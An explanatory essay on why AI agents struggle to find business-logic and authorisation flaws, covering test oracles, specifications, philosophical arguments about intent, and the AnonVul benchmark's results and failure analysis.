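# Why Inferring What Code Is Supposed to Do Is Harder Than Finding What It Does

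## What a program does and what it is meant to do

A software flaw is a gap between what a program does and what it should do. Anyone can recognize some flaws without knowing what the program is for, such as a crash when a user types an unexpected character. Other flaws exist only because of what the developers wanted. If one customer of a billing service can open another customer's invoice, the code may have run exactly as written, without errors, but the program is still wrong because the people behind the service wanted invoices to be private.

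Security researchers now look for both kinds of flaw with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They usually run the model as an agent, in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run programs and act on the results. Flaws that depend on what the developers intended are harder for these agents to find. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes them as harder than usual to discover. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues had six agents look for 132 such flaws, and the best agent succeeded in under a quarter of its attempts.

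The reason for this is less clear. The code may not contain the rule that such a flaw breaks. Or it may contain enough evidence to infer the rule, but models may be bad at inferring it. Or models may infer it well enough once something directs them to the right place. The answer matters beyond software security, because a model that cannot work out what a developer wanted from a hundred thousand lines of code may also struggle to work out what a user wants from a two-line request.

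### Behaviour, intent and specification

A program's behaviour is what it does on each input, and the code, together with the machine it runs on, fixes it. Its intent is what the people responsible for the program want it to do, whether or not they ever wrote that down. (Programs want nothing, so "the program's intent" is always shorthand for theirs.)

A specification connects the two by stating intended behaviour precisely enough to check a program against. For a small program it can be very short. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the example of a program that squares its input. Its specification is that for every input i, the output o must satisfy o = i², and this one line covers infinitely many runs. Few working programs come with a specification like this. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners write test plans but do not often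 write specifications.

When a program has no specification, people tend to treat its behaviour as the specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate the main Python interpreter into a language for machine-checked proofs. They note that Python has no precise written definition, so in practice "Python" means whatever this interpreter does. Taken literally, this means the interpreter can never be wrong, yet the project produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of them concern crashes or corrupted memory, which are unwanted in any interpreter. To call any of the others a bug, someone had to compare the interpreter's behaviour with some other standard.

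Most intent that people do state comes in smaller pieces, such as invariants. An invariant is a rule that should hold whenever the program runs, such as "only the owner may read an invoice". Anthropic defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the unstated invariants the software ought to follow. When the broken rule is particular to one application, the bug is usually called a business-logic flaw. An authorisation flaw, also known as broken access control, lets someone act on something the operators did not want them to touch. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, ranks broken access control first.

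### Two routes to an invoice

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, compare an authorisation flaw with a more conventional one in a small web application. The application answers requests at a set of addresses, called routes, and each route has a handler, the function that produces the answer. The two routes they compare both concern invoices, and their handlers are in the same file and have the same login check, which rejects anyone who has not signed in.

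The search route pastes the words a user types into a query written in SQL, the language of most databases. If the user types a fragment of SQL, it becomes part of the query and can change what the query does. This is called an injection flaw. The developer fixes it by passing the user's words to the database separately, as a value to match rather than as part of the command. User input must not be able to alter a query in any application, so the makers of a scanning tool can write this rule once for each programming language. They list the functions that read from a request and the operations that must never receive that data raw, and the tool traces the paths between them.

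The lookup route takes an invoice number from the web address and returns the invoice with that number. The login check confirms that the caller has an account, but nothing checks that the invoice belongs to that account. A customer looking at invoice 1041 can change the address to 1042 and read another customer's invoice. The fix adds a condition to the query that the invoice must belong to the caller's account.

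Duarte and colleagues point out that the same lookup handler would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. Everyone in a small firm's accounts office, for example, might be allowed to see everything. The handler would still return the same invoice for each number, and only the wishes of the people running the application would differ, so studying those few lines alone can't settle whether they contain a flaw. The rest of the application may well hold clues, such as a database column that records which account owns each invoice, and the dispute over why models struggle is largely about how much can be inferred from such clues.

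Duarte and colleagues write the missing piece as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on resource r. In the billing service, permitted(u, r) is true when r belongs to u's account. In the accounts office, it is true for every u who has logged in. The code determines a different relation, serves(u, r), which is true when the application would let u act on r. An authorisation flaw is any pair (u, r) for which serves(u, r) is true and permitted(u, r) is false. For the lookup handler, serves is true of every logged-in user and every invoice in both applications, so whether the handler has a flaw depends only on permitted.

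Code can cause serious harm even when it does nothing odd. Duarte and colleagues recount that in November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a website that handles peer review for many machine-learning conferences, revealed who wrote and who reviewed each of over 10,000 papers submitted to one conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. At a journal that publishes its reviewers' names, a server that returned those names would have been working correctly.

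Working out what a program does can be laborious. A handler may lack a check because an earlier layer of the application confines users to their own records, so whether the omission is a flaw depends on the whole program. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' test set have a median of 220 routes and as many as 999. A handler may also have a check that tests the wrong thing, such as the wrong role. So a model that misses an authorisation flaw may have failed to open the right file rather than misunderstood what the program was meant to do.

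### What gives a flaw away

Yang and colleagues, whose AnonVul benchmark contains 132 flaws, sort software flaws into three tiers by how specific the broken rule is to one application. Flaws in each successive tier show fewer outward signs of failure.

The bottom tier holds flaws that break the rules of the language runtime, the layer that manages memory and threads. For example, a program reads past the end of a buffer, or two of its threads corrupt each other's data. Such flaws often show up when the operating system kills the process, a memory checker raises an alarm, or the program hangs. Flaws in the middle tier break the rules of a component that many applications share, such as a database, a file system or a command shell. The injection flaw in the invoice search is one of these. It may not crash anything, but a tool can search for its recognisable pattern, in which user input flows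 into a dangerous operation. The top tier holds business-logic flaws, which break the application's own policy on users, resources and workflows and have no general signature.

Yang and colleagues discuss an example from Graylog, a program for managing logs. Ordinary users could create access tokens, which are credentials that let software act on someone's behalf, but Graylog's policy limited them to tokens for their own accounts. Each request to create a token specifies the account that will own it. In the faulty versions, the code checked that the caller had permission to create tokens, then issued one for whichever account the request specified. An ordinary user who entered an administrator's public identifier received a token with the administrator's powers. The attack differed from a legitimate request only in that the caller and the token's owner were different people, and the server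 replied to both with the same success message.

To score agents on flaws like this automatically, Yang and colleagues had to describe each flaw separately and build a detector from that description, using the published advisory, the affected code and the developers' repair. The Graylog detector, for example, fires only when an unauthorised caller creates a token for somebody else. The team then confirmed that each detector fires on the faulty version of its program and not on the repaired one. Someone had to write down the relevant policy for each of the 132 flaws before a machine could recognise a violation, whereas detecting crashes would have required no description of the application.

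### The oracle problem

Yang and colleagues had to build what software testers call a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed result is right or wrong. Barr and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They define an oracle as a partial function from sequences of inputs and observed responses to true or false, partial because it may be undefined for some sequences. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining an oracle. Barr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances helped with judging the outputs, which a person still had to do by hand in most industrial testing.

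Crashes escape the problem. Barr and colleagues class a crash detector as an implicit oracle, one that relies on general knowledge, for example that a buffer overflow is nearly always an error, and needs neither a specification nor any familiarity with what the program is for. Fuzzing depends on this. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and waits for it to fall over, and it can do so all night without supervision because the same verdict applies to every input and to almost every program. (Almost, because crashing can be the desired result, as in systems that engineers build in order to find crashes.)

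Barr and colleagues compare any oracle D with an imagined ground truth G that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)). An oracle that accepts every run that ends without a crash is close to complete, since correct runs seldom crash, but it is far from sound, since it accepts the stranger's invoice and the administrator's token.

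People who evaluate bug-finding tools ask much the same two questions when they measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If an application has ten flaws and a tool files eight reports, six of them correct, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A tool that reports only crashes has high precision but finds almost no business-logic flaws. A tool that reports every route that fetches a record by number could bring recall on flaws like the invoice lookup close to 100%, but the false alarms would overwhelm the maintainers. Because either measure is hard to interpret alone, Duarte and colleagues give both for their tool. It found 19 of 30 known flaws, and a language model confirmed 51% of its reports.

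In Barr and colleagues' survey, the last resort when neither a specification nor an implicit oracle is enough is a person, who may know of expectations and norms that nobody recorded. A language model that looks for business-logic flaws has to take that person's place.

### How far machines can check behaviour

Finding what a program does is also hard, and in one sense no method can fully succeed. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If a perfect crash-checker existed, for example, we could use it to find out whether a program finishes. From any program P, we could build a new program that runs P, suppresses any crash in it, and then crashes on purpose once P has finished. The new program crashes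 exactly when P finishes, so the checker would reveal, for any P, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that handles every program, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. The code also determines whether a program will crash on a given input before anyone checks, and anyone can find out by running the program on that input, unless the run never ends. Intent can't be checked this way. Running the invoice lookup, for example, doesn't show that invoices are meant to be private.

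Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's language model, prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A separate program checks each step of the proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software, so they already had test entry points, short programs that feed arbitrary data into a library. According to OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an automatic step turned these fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the code met them. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

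EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

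The property was the same at all 239 entry points, and stating it did not require knowing what any library was for. Assertions are a partial exception. An assertion is a check that a developer wrote into the code, such as that a counter never falls below zero, so it records a little of that developer's intent. But because the developer had already written it down, Claude only had to prove that the program obeyed it. These proofs do require inferring some unwritten rules, such as that an index always stays below the length of its array. A wrong guess about such a rule does little harm because the proof will fail, but no failed proof would expose a wrong guess about who may read an invoice.

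Before anyone can prove a property particular to one program, someone has to specify it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messenger. One was forward secrecy, which means that a key stolen today does not expose yesterday's messages. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal account of how the processor executes machine code. If the specifications misstate what Signal ought to guarantee, the proofs remain valid but do not establish that guarantee.

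Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim. But the Signal project supports it, because the agents that wrote the proofs worked autonomously, while the agent that wrote the specifications had human guidance.

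## The view that the intended rule is not in the code

One explanation for why models struggle with business-logic flaws is that the rule they need is missing from what they read. If so, neither a more capable model nor a human expert would do better. The invoice lookup makes this view plausible, because the same handler is correct in the accounts office and faulty in the billing service. Anyone who sees only the handler has to give the same verdict on both, so one verdict will be wrong.

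The argument also works for whole applications. Among all real or possible applications that look identical to a reader, including their comments, let p be the share whose owners want invoices to be private. A reader who always gives the more common answer is right for a fraction max(p, 1 − p) of them, and no reader can do better. This is no better than chance when p is 0.5, but if reading the whole application brings p close to 0 or 1, the missing information hardly matters. People who think the missing information is the main obstacle can draw on arguments from programming, requirements engineering and philosophy, some forty years old.

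### What programmers know and have not written down

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur drew on the experience of programming teams to argue that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that program texts and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

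Naur thought that a programmer's theory goes beyond the documents in three areas. The programmer can explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing design. In the billing service, the lookup handler's code would be the same whether it lacks an ownership check because customers share invoices or because somebody forgot, but a programmer with the theory would know which reason is correct.

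One of his cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to build on it to make a compiler for a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and the right to ask group A for advice. Even so, several of its major proposals for adding the new language features made no use of facilities already in the compiler's structure, and relied instead on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that later additions had made it useless.

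Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapts for each customer. The producer's fault-finders had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but still regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily clear up.

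Naur concluded that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". But his cases, which he knew partly from other people's accounts, support a weaker claim. He reports that the compiler's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, and he attributes the trouble at the installations to the programmers' inadequate understanding of documents they already had. In both cases, at least some of the information was in the documents, and capable readers failed to use it. That looks more like a failure of inference, or of knowing where to look, than a lack of information.

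Naur thought no document could be enough because applying a theory requires recognising that a new situation resembles an old one. He thought people could no more write down criteria for this than for recognising faces, tunes or the tastes of wines. This is a good argument against replacing programmers with a rulebook, but it is less convincing against the idea that a reader could learn the theory from examples, since software now recognises faces and tunes without anyone having written down the criteria. Naur himself thought newcomers could acquire a theory by working alongside people who had it, much as people learn to play an instrument.

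### Requirements about the world outside the machine

Naur's programmers needed to know about the part of the world their program served. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gives a more exact version of this idea. Requirements engineering is the study of how to establish what a system should achieve. Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which the developers build, from its environment. *Terminology*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes that takes its definitions from their paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. In a later summary of the work, Zave writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

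Their framework relates three statements:

- R, the requirement, describes what people want to be true in the environment.
- S, the specification, describes what the machine must do where it meets the environment, such as which signal it sends after which reading.
- K, the domain knowledge, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.

The developers have done their job when S, K ⊢ R, meaning that R follows logically from S and K. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this condition to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Proving that the code meets S therefore establishes R only if K is also true.

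An example from van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, concerns a car with an automatic handbrake. In a simplified form, the statements are these:

- R: The handbrake comes off only when the driver wants to set off.
- S: The controller releases the handbrake only when the sensor reports that the engine is speeding up.
- K1: The handbrake comes off only when the controller releases it, and the sensor reports that the engine is speeding up only when it is.
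- K2: The engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator.
- K3: The driver presses the accelerator only when he or she wants to set off.

Suppose the handbrake comes off. Then the controller released it (K1), so the sensor had reported that the engine was speeding up (S), and it really was (K1). The driver had therefore pressed the accelerator (K2), which means the driver wanted to set off (K3). So R follows.

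But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. On a hot day, this can happen while the driver is sitting in a parked car with no intention of driving. K2 is then false, so the controller releases the handbrake as S allows, and R fails. Someone could check every line of the controller against S without finding the mistake, because the mistake is in K2, which is an assumption about how cars behave.

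Real systems may have failed this way. Van Lamsweerde repeats Jackson's example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on a film of water.

The formula shows that a reader of code may lack either R or a fact about the environment. In the invoice lookup, the reader lacks R because nobody has stated who should see which invoice, while in the handbrake example the reader may know R but lack a fact about the environment. The billing service could also depend on such a fact. Suppose its developers add the ownership check, and customers sign in with a code that the service sends to their phones. Invoices then stay private only if each customer is the only person who receives messages at the number on the account. Phone companies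 give old numbers to new subscribers, so a stranger could eventually sign in and read someone else's invoices even though every check in the code works as its developers planned.

### Kripke on malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that studying a machine in complete detail, without its documents, would not settle even whether it was working properly. He made the argument in a footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures two years later. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript. Functionalism is a family of theories that define mental states by the roles they play. One version treats them much like the states of a running program. Functionalism was Kripke's target, but the important step in his argument concerns ordinary machines.

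Suppose a machine appears to multiply. Burgess invents a rival operation, "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some number N and zero otherwise. N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, so every answer the machine ever gives fits both operations. We can't settle the matter by saying that the machine would give the right product for larger numbers if it didn't break down, because that assumes we already know what counts as breaking down. If its makers wanted it to nultiply, giving the product for numbers above N would be a malfunction.

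Kripke concluded that "x is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property of the machine x. The complete statement is "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of program y", and the machine's designers chose y, since nothing in its physics determines it. Burgess suggests that we overlook this because the machines we come across have designers with definite intentions and are not, in Kripke's phrase, objects that just fell from the sky.

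Readers of Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), a philosopher's exposition of the argument on his blog, raised an obvious objection in the comments. One of them, a former programmer, wrote that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but logic gates are not, so that anyone who opened the machine could tell what it was doing. Another described a pocket calculator that shows "Error" for sums above 10⁹⁹. The calculator might be an adding machine that fails above that limit, or its makers might have wanted exactly this behaviour, including the error message. Opening it up would explain why the message appears without showing which description is right. (The same reader pointed out that engineers design fuses to blow.)

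The calculator's owner seems to have the stronger argument, at least about software. Inspecting a program can show what it does on inputs nobody has tried, but the dispute is about which of those results are wrong.

Some philosophers reject Kripke's argument as it applies to computation. Edward Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), argues that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's criticism and need not be circular. Even if Stabler is right, his argument settles only which function a machine computes, and nobody disputes what the invoice handler computes. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, divides so-called miscomputations into hardware problems and programming errors. The handler's fault is a programming error, since the hardware executed the code correctly. For software, then, Kripke's point applies to the program's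 purpose rather than to the function the machine computes. A program is faulty only as an attempt at some purpose, and several purposes can fit the same program.

Written documents don't remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose a help page stored with the code states that customers see only their own invoices, while the code lets them see everyone's. The code may be wrong, or the help page may be out of date. Raymond Turner, in *Computational Intention*, separates the question of whether a program and its specification agree from the question of which one governs the other. Comparing them shows only whether they agree, and people's intentions determine which one governs.

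One reply to Kripke is that we can ask the programmer which rule was intended. Feser thinks this reply supports Kripke, because anyone who asks the programmer has accepted that the answer isn't in the machine.

### The intent gap

Shuvendu Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, applies a similar argument to AI-written code. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), he calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". He regards it as an old problem in software engineering that AI makes much worse, because models produce code faster than people can review it and the code looks right even when it is wrong.

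Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a typical model's program keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. But the user might have wanted only the numbers that appear once, which would be [1, 3, 4]. The function's name, `remove_duplicates`, fits both results. Lahiri writes that a human developer would resolve the ambiguity through domain knowledge and conversation, whereas a model relies on statistical patterns in its training data that aren't grounded in what this user wants.

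Lahiri wants models to turn requests into specifications that a computer can check, such as a condition that every number in the result appears exactly once in the original list. Somebody then has to check the specification, and he claims that the user is the only oracle for this, since the intent exists only in the user's head. The oracle problem therefore applies to the specification as well as the code. A tester can judge the code against the specification, but has no further document against which to judge the specification.

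Some of Lahiri's own research reduces the user's role. Given some examples of inputs with their correct outputs, a program can test whether a specification accepts them, then alter the outputs and test whether it rejects the altered versions. He describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies this, even when the lists have elements in common. The automatic test exposed the gap without anyone consulting a user. But the method needs correct outputs to start from, so a person must already have judged what correct means, and in that sense Lahiri's claim still holds.

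### How far guessing can go

These arguments establish that code does not logically determine intent, but a person looking for flaws can manage with much less than logical certainty, as Kripke's best-known example shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the example, in which an imaginary sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If you have never added numbers that large, all your past sums fit both functions. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild" and allows that anyone who made it sincerely would be crazy. He insists only that it is logically possible, and asks what fact about you makes it false.

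The sceptic grants that you know everything about your own mind and past behaviour, and still denies that any of it fixes what you meant. Someone reviewing code has an easier task, because the owners of a billing service usually want something definite, and the reviewer only needs to guess it correctly most of the time. Nobody sells calculators that nultiply, so a reviewer who assumes that a calculator multiplies will almost never be wrong (in the terms used above, p is very close to 1).

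Many business rules are probably like this. Most companies that bill customers want the bills to be private. If the database also records an owner for each invoice, and twenty other routes check the owner before returning anything, then the idea that the developers deliberately left one route open seems almost as strange as quus. The evidence can also come from outside the code. Nothing in the handbrake controller refers to air conditioning, but a person who knows about cars might think of it, and so might a language model, since its training data includes a great deal about cars.

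Lahiri's objection to statistical patterns is hasty for the same reason. Most people who ask a programmer to remove duplicates probably want to keep one copy of each item. What other people have meant by a phrase is evidence of what this user means by it, although it will mislead a model when the user wants something unusual.

There is also some direct evidence that readers can recover unstated intent. Lahiri reports an experiment in which language models read plain-English descriptions of functions and wrote conditions that the functions' outputs should satisfy. These conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark taken from large Java projects. The models were of GPT-4's generation or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of what current models can do. The result also doesn't show why the models missed the other bugs. The descriptions may have lacked the necessary information,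 or the models may have used it poorly.

People find flaws of this kind too. Yang and colleagues could build detectors for their 132 flaws because each had a published advisory, which means someone had already noticed it. One was the Graylog flaw, in which the server gave an attacker the same success message as it gave a legitimate user. People could not have written these advisories without knowing the intended rules.

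### What reviewers can ask

A defender of the missing-information view can reply that the people who found these flaws may have had more than the code. A reviewer inside a company may have been in the meeting where someone promised customers that their invoices would be private. An outsider can open a trial account, read the sales pages or write to the support desk. The fault-finders in Naur's second case had spent years with their system, and Lahiri's human developer can also rely on conversation. An agent with only a copy of the code has none of these sources. When people do better than such an agent, some of the difference may come from this extra information rather than from better reading of the code.

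Reporting a suspected flaw is a way of asking the maintainers what they intended. The finder describes what the program does, and the maintainers decide whether they wanted it to do that. If they did, they have no reason to publish an advisory, so published advisories mostly record guesses that the maintainers confirmed. They show that people can guess unstated rules correctly, but not how often people guess wrong.

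Sometimes the user has not yet decided what the rule is. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that writes several candidate programs for a request, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user whether a possible result is right. In one exchange, the user wants the elements that two lists share, and the tool asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user says no, which rules out the programs that keep repeats. The user may never have thought about repeats before seeing the question. TiCoder also accepts the answer "Undef" (undefined), so a user does not have to call every result right or wrong.

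Business rules also have gaps like this. Suppose one of the billing service's customers sells her company, and the buyer takes over the account and can now read invoices from before the sale. The developers may never have considered whether to allow this, although the code has to do something when the buyer opens the page. Until they decide, there is no intention for a reader to recover, however much the reader knows. A model that reported a flaw or approved the code would be guessing at a decision nobody had made. It would be more useful to ask the developers what they want.

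Undecided rules can't explain much of the agents' poor performance on the flaws Yang and colleagues studied, though. The developers had repaired all 132, so by then they had decided what the code should do, even if in some cases only because of the report.

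## The view that AI models are poor at working out unstated rules

If the developers had settled on a rule and an outsider had already worked it out, an agent that misses the flaw may be bad at inferring rules. The best evidence for this view comes from AnonVul, the benchmark of 132 business-logic flaws that Yang and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University. The team counted how many flaws the agents found and classified what went wrong in every failed attempt.

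### How AnonVul tests an agent

The flaws come from public advisories about open-source software, published between January 2025 and March 2026. Yang and colleagues started with 154 candidates and dropped 22 that they could not reproduce faithfully, mostly because there was too little public evidence.

A model that has read about a program's past flaws could report one from memory without inferring anything. To prevent this, the team removed product names, version numbers and advisory identifiers from everything the agent could see. Graylog, the log manager, became "operations-console". They also disguised smaller details, such as web addresses and port numbers, that together might identify the product. They kept the roles, permissions and workflows, because an agent needs these to work out who should be allowed to do what. They then checked that each disguised program still had its flaw.

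Each agent received a running copy of the application, an account with limited permissions, and instructions to look for logic flaws, but was not told which flaw to look for. A hidden detector checked for the forbidden effect, such as a changed record or protected information in a reply. Each of the six agents had one attempt at each flaw with the source code and one without, for a total of 1,584 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

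An agent gets credit only for the flaw that the benchmark's builders had in mind. If it finds another real flaw in the same program, it scores nothing, so the results understate how many flaws the agents can find.

The most successful agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found the flaw in 23.11% of its attempts. Across all six agents, access to source code raised the success rate from 11.11% to 18.06%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 11.36% to 25.00%. Of the 132 flaws, 69 were not found by any agent, with or without source code, and another 20 were found by only one agent.

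The improvement with source code suggests that the code contains some useful evidence of the rules, but the improvement may come mostly from the agent seeing which features exist and how to reach them.

The agents' success rate was nine percentage points higher on authorisation flaws than on the rest. They never succeeded on the flaws that Yang and colleagues label "semantic context", which require the agent to interpret what something means in its setting. This pattern would appear if the agents relied on common rules, such as that people may change only their own records, and struggled with unusual ones. But the reported rates imply that the semantic context group has only about six flaws, too few to show whether this explanation is right.

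AnonVul includes no crashes or injection flaws for comparison, and no human testers worked under the same limits. It therefore can't show that models are worse at inferring rules than at other parts of the job, or worse than people would be in 20 minutes. The individual attempts are more informative on these questions than the totals.

### Two rules that agents missed

In the Graylog case, ordinary users are supposed to create access tokens only for themselves. An agent could notice that the caller and the token's owner can be different people with different levels of authority, but not ask whether the caller should be able to create a token for the owner. Yang and colleagues report that the discovery rate for this flaw fell by 40% once they disguised the product.

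In Gitea, a program for hosting code, the rule was that collaborators with read-only access must not obtain unpublished releases. Breaking the rule takes no unusual tools or long series of steps. Opus 4.8 worked out the rule without seeing any source code. GPT-5.4, with the same access, reported four genuine defects but never recognised that the release was unpublished or that the collaborator should not have it. When GPT-5.4 could read the code, it found the flaw, and so did GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Eight of the twelve attempts failed.

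Gitea's rule was evidently available to a capable reader, since Opus 4.8 inferred it from the running application alone. GPT-5.4's two results suggest that a model may infer a rule from one body of evidence and miss it in another. They could also be luck. When Yang and colleagues reran ten attempts that had succeeded, five of them failed. (They deliberately included those five reversals in the sample, so it doesn't show how often this happens.)

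### Why the attempts failed

Yang and colleagues sorted the 1,353 failed attempts into five classes. The largest, at 34.59%, is policy inference failure, in which the agent does not identify who should be denied what, and under what circumstances.

In process control failures (24.24%), the agent could not carry out a proper test. On Spree, a program for online shops, GLM 5.2 read the relevant code and then used 106 actions to request orders whose numbers it had made up. In wrong direction failures (22.25%), the agent pursued a different issue or misunderstood the application's interface. In self-assessment failures (14.41%), the agent misjudged its results. One agent, for example, decided that it had broken into a page that displayed "401 Unauthorized", because the server had delivered the page with a success code. In evidence handling failures, the remaining 4.51%, the agent saw the decisive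 evidence but didn't use it.

The mix of failures varies a great deal between models. The table gives each model's success rate, then the share of its failures in each class.

| Model | Success rate | Policy inference | Process control | Wrong direction | Self-assessment | Evidence handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.1% | 59.1% | 9.4% | 10.3% | 18.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 31.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
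| GPT-5.4 | 18.2% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 5.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | 17.4% | 31.2% | 36.2% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.7% | 28.1% | 55.8% | 7.6% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4.6% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 23.0% | 27.8% | 2.0% |

Taken at face value, these figures support a limited version of the view that models are poor at inferring rules. Only about a third of the failures were policy inference failures. Even if all 468 of those had been successes, the agents would have succeeded in only 44% of their attempts. The same calculation gives 69% for Opus 4.8, the best agent, so the unstated rule was the main obstacle for that agent.

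Opus 4.8, the best agent, had the most policy inference failures, with 120, while Kimi K2.6, one of the weakest, had 70. Kimi K2.6's count may be lower because each failed attempt receives only one label, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the point where a missing rule would matter. Kimi K2.6 had 139 process control failures, and nobody knows how many of those attempts would have failed over a missing rule if the agent had got further. If this explanation is right, policy inference will account for a growing share of failures as agents improve at everything else.

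GPT-5.4 doesn't fit that account. It succeeded about as often as Sonnet 4.6 but had less than half as many policy inference failures and many more wrong direction failures. Some of this difference may come from how Yang and colleagues separated the two classes. On Moodle, a program for running online courses, GPT-5.4 reported some exposed installation files but never tested the target rule, which was that a coordinator may not read protected data about another group of students. Yang and colleagues class this as wrong direction, although they also write that the agent missed the relevant policy. On Gitea, GPT-5.4 also reported real defects and overlooked the rule, but they use that attempt to illustrate policy inference failure.

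An agent that doesn't know which rule matters will usually look at something else, so the two labels can describe the same failure. Together, the two classes account for 69% of failures for Opus 4.8, 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 72% for GPT-5.4, which makes the three models look much more alike. This sum overstates their trouble with rules, because the wrong direction class also includes agents that misunderstood an interface. The true share probably lies between the two counts. Yang and colleagues don't report how often independent raters agreed on the labels, so it is hard to be more exact.

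### What a product's name adds

Yang and colleagues repeated the trials on 20 of the flaws with the product, package and version names restored. The agents' success rate rose from 21.25% (51 of 240 attempts) to 40.83% (98 of 240). The types of failure also changed, with policy inference accounting for only 7 of the remaining 142 (4.9%), process control for 47.9% and wrong direction for 33.8%.

The name seems to have supplied the missing rule. If so, the models had trouble working out the rule from the application, and did much better when they could recall what the product was supposed to do.

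However, the class figures are less reliable than they look. Some of these attempts left only sparse records, and if one of those ran out before producing a relevant candidate, Yang and colleagues assigned it to process control by default. They treat these labels as low-confidence and do not report how many there were. At the extreme, if every failure labelled process control was actually a failure to infer the rule, policy inference would account for 53% of the failures instead of 5%.

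The team also picked the 20 flaws to balance earlier successes and failures, so they were not a random sample. This probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. In the anonymised trials, policy inference accounted for 30.3% of failures even on the flaws that at least one agent had solved.

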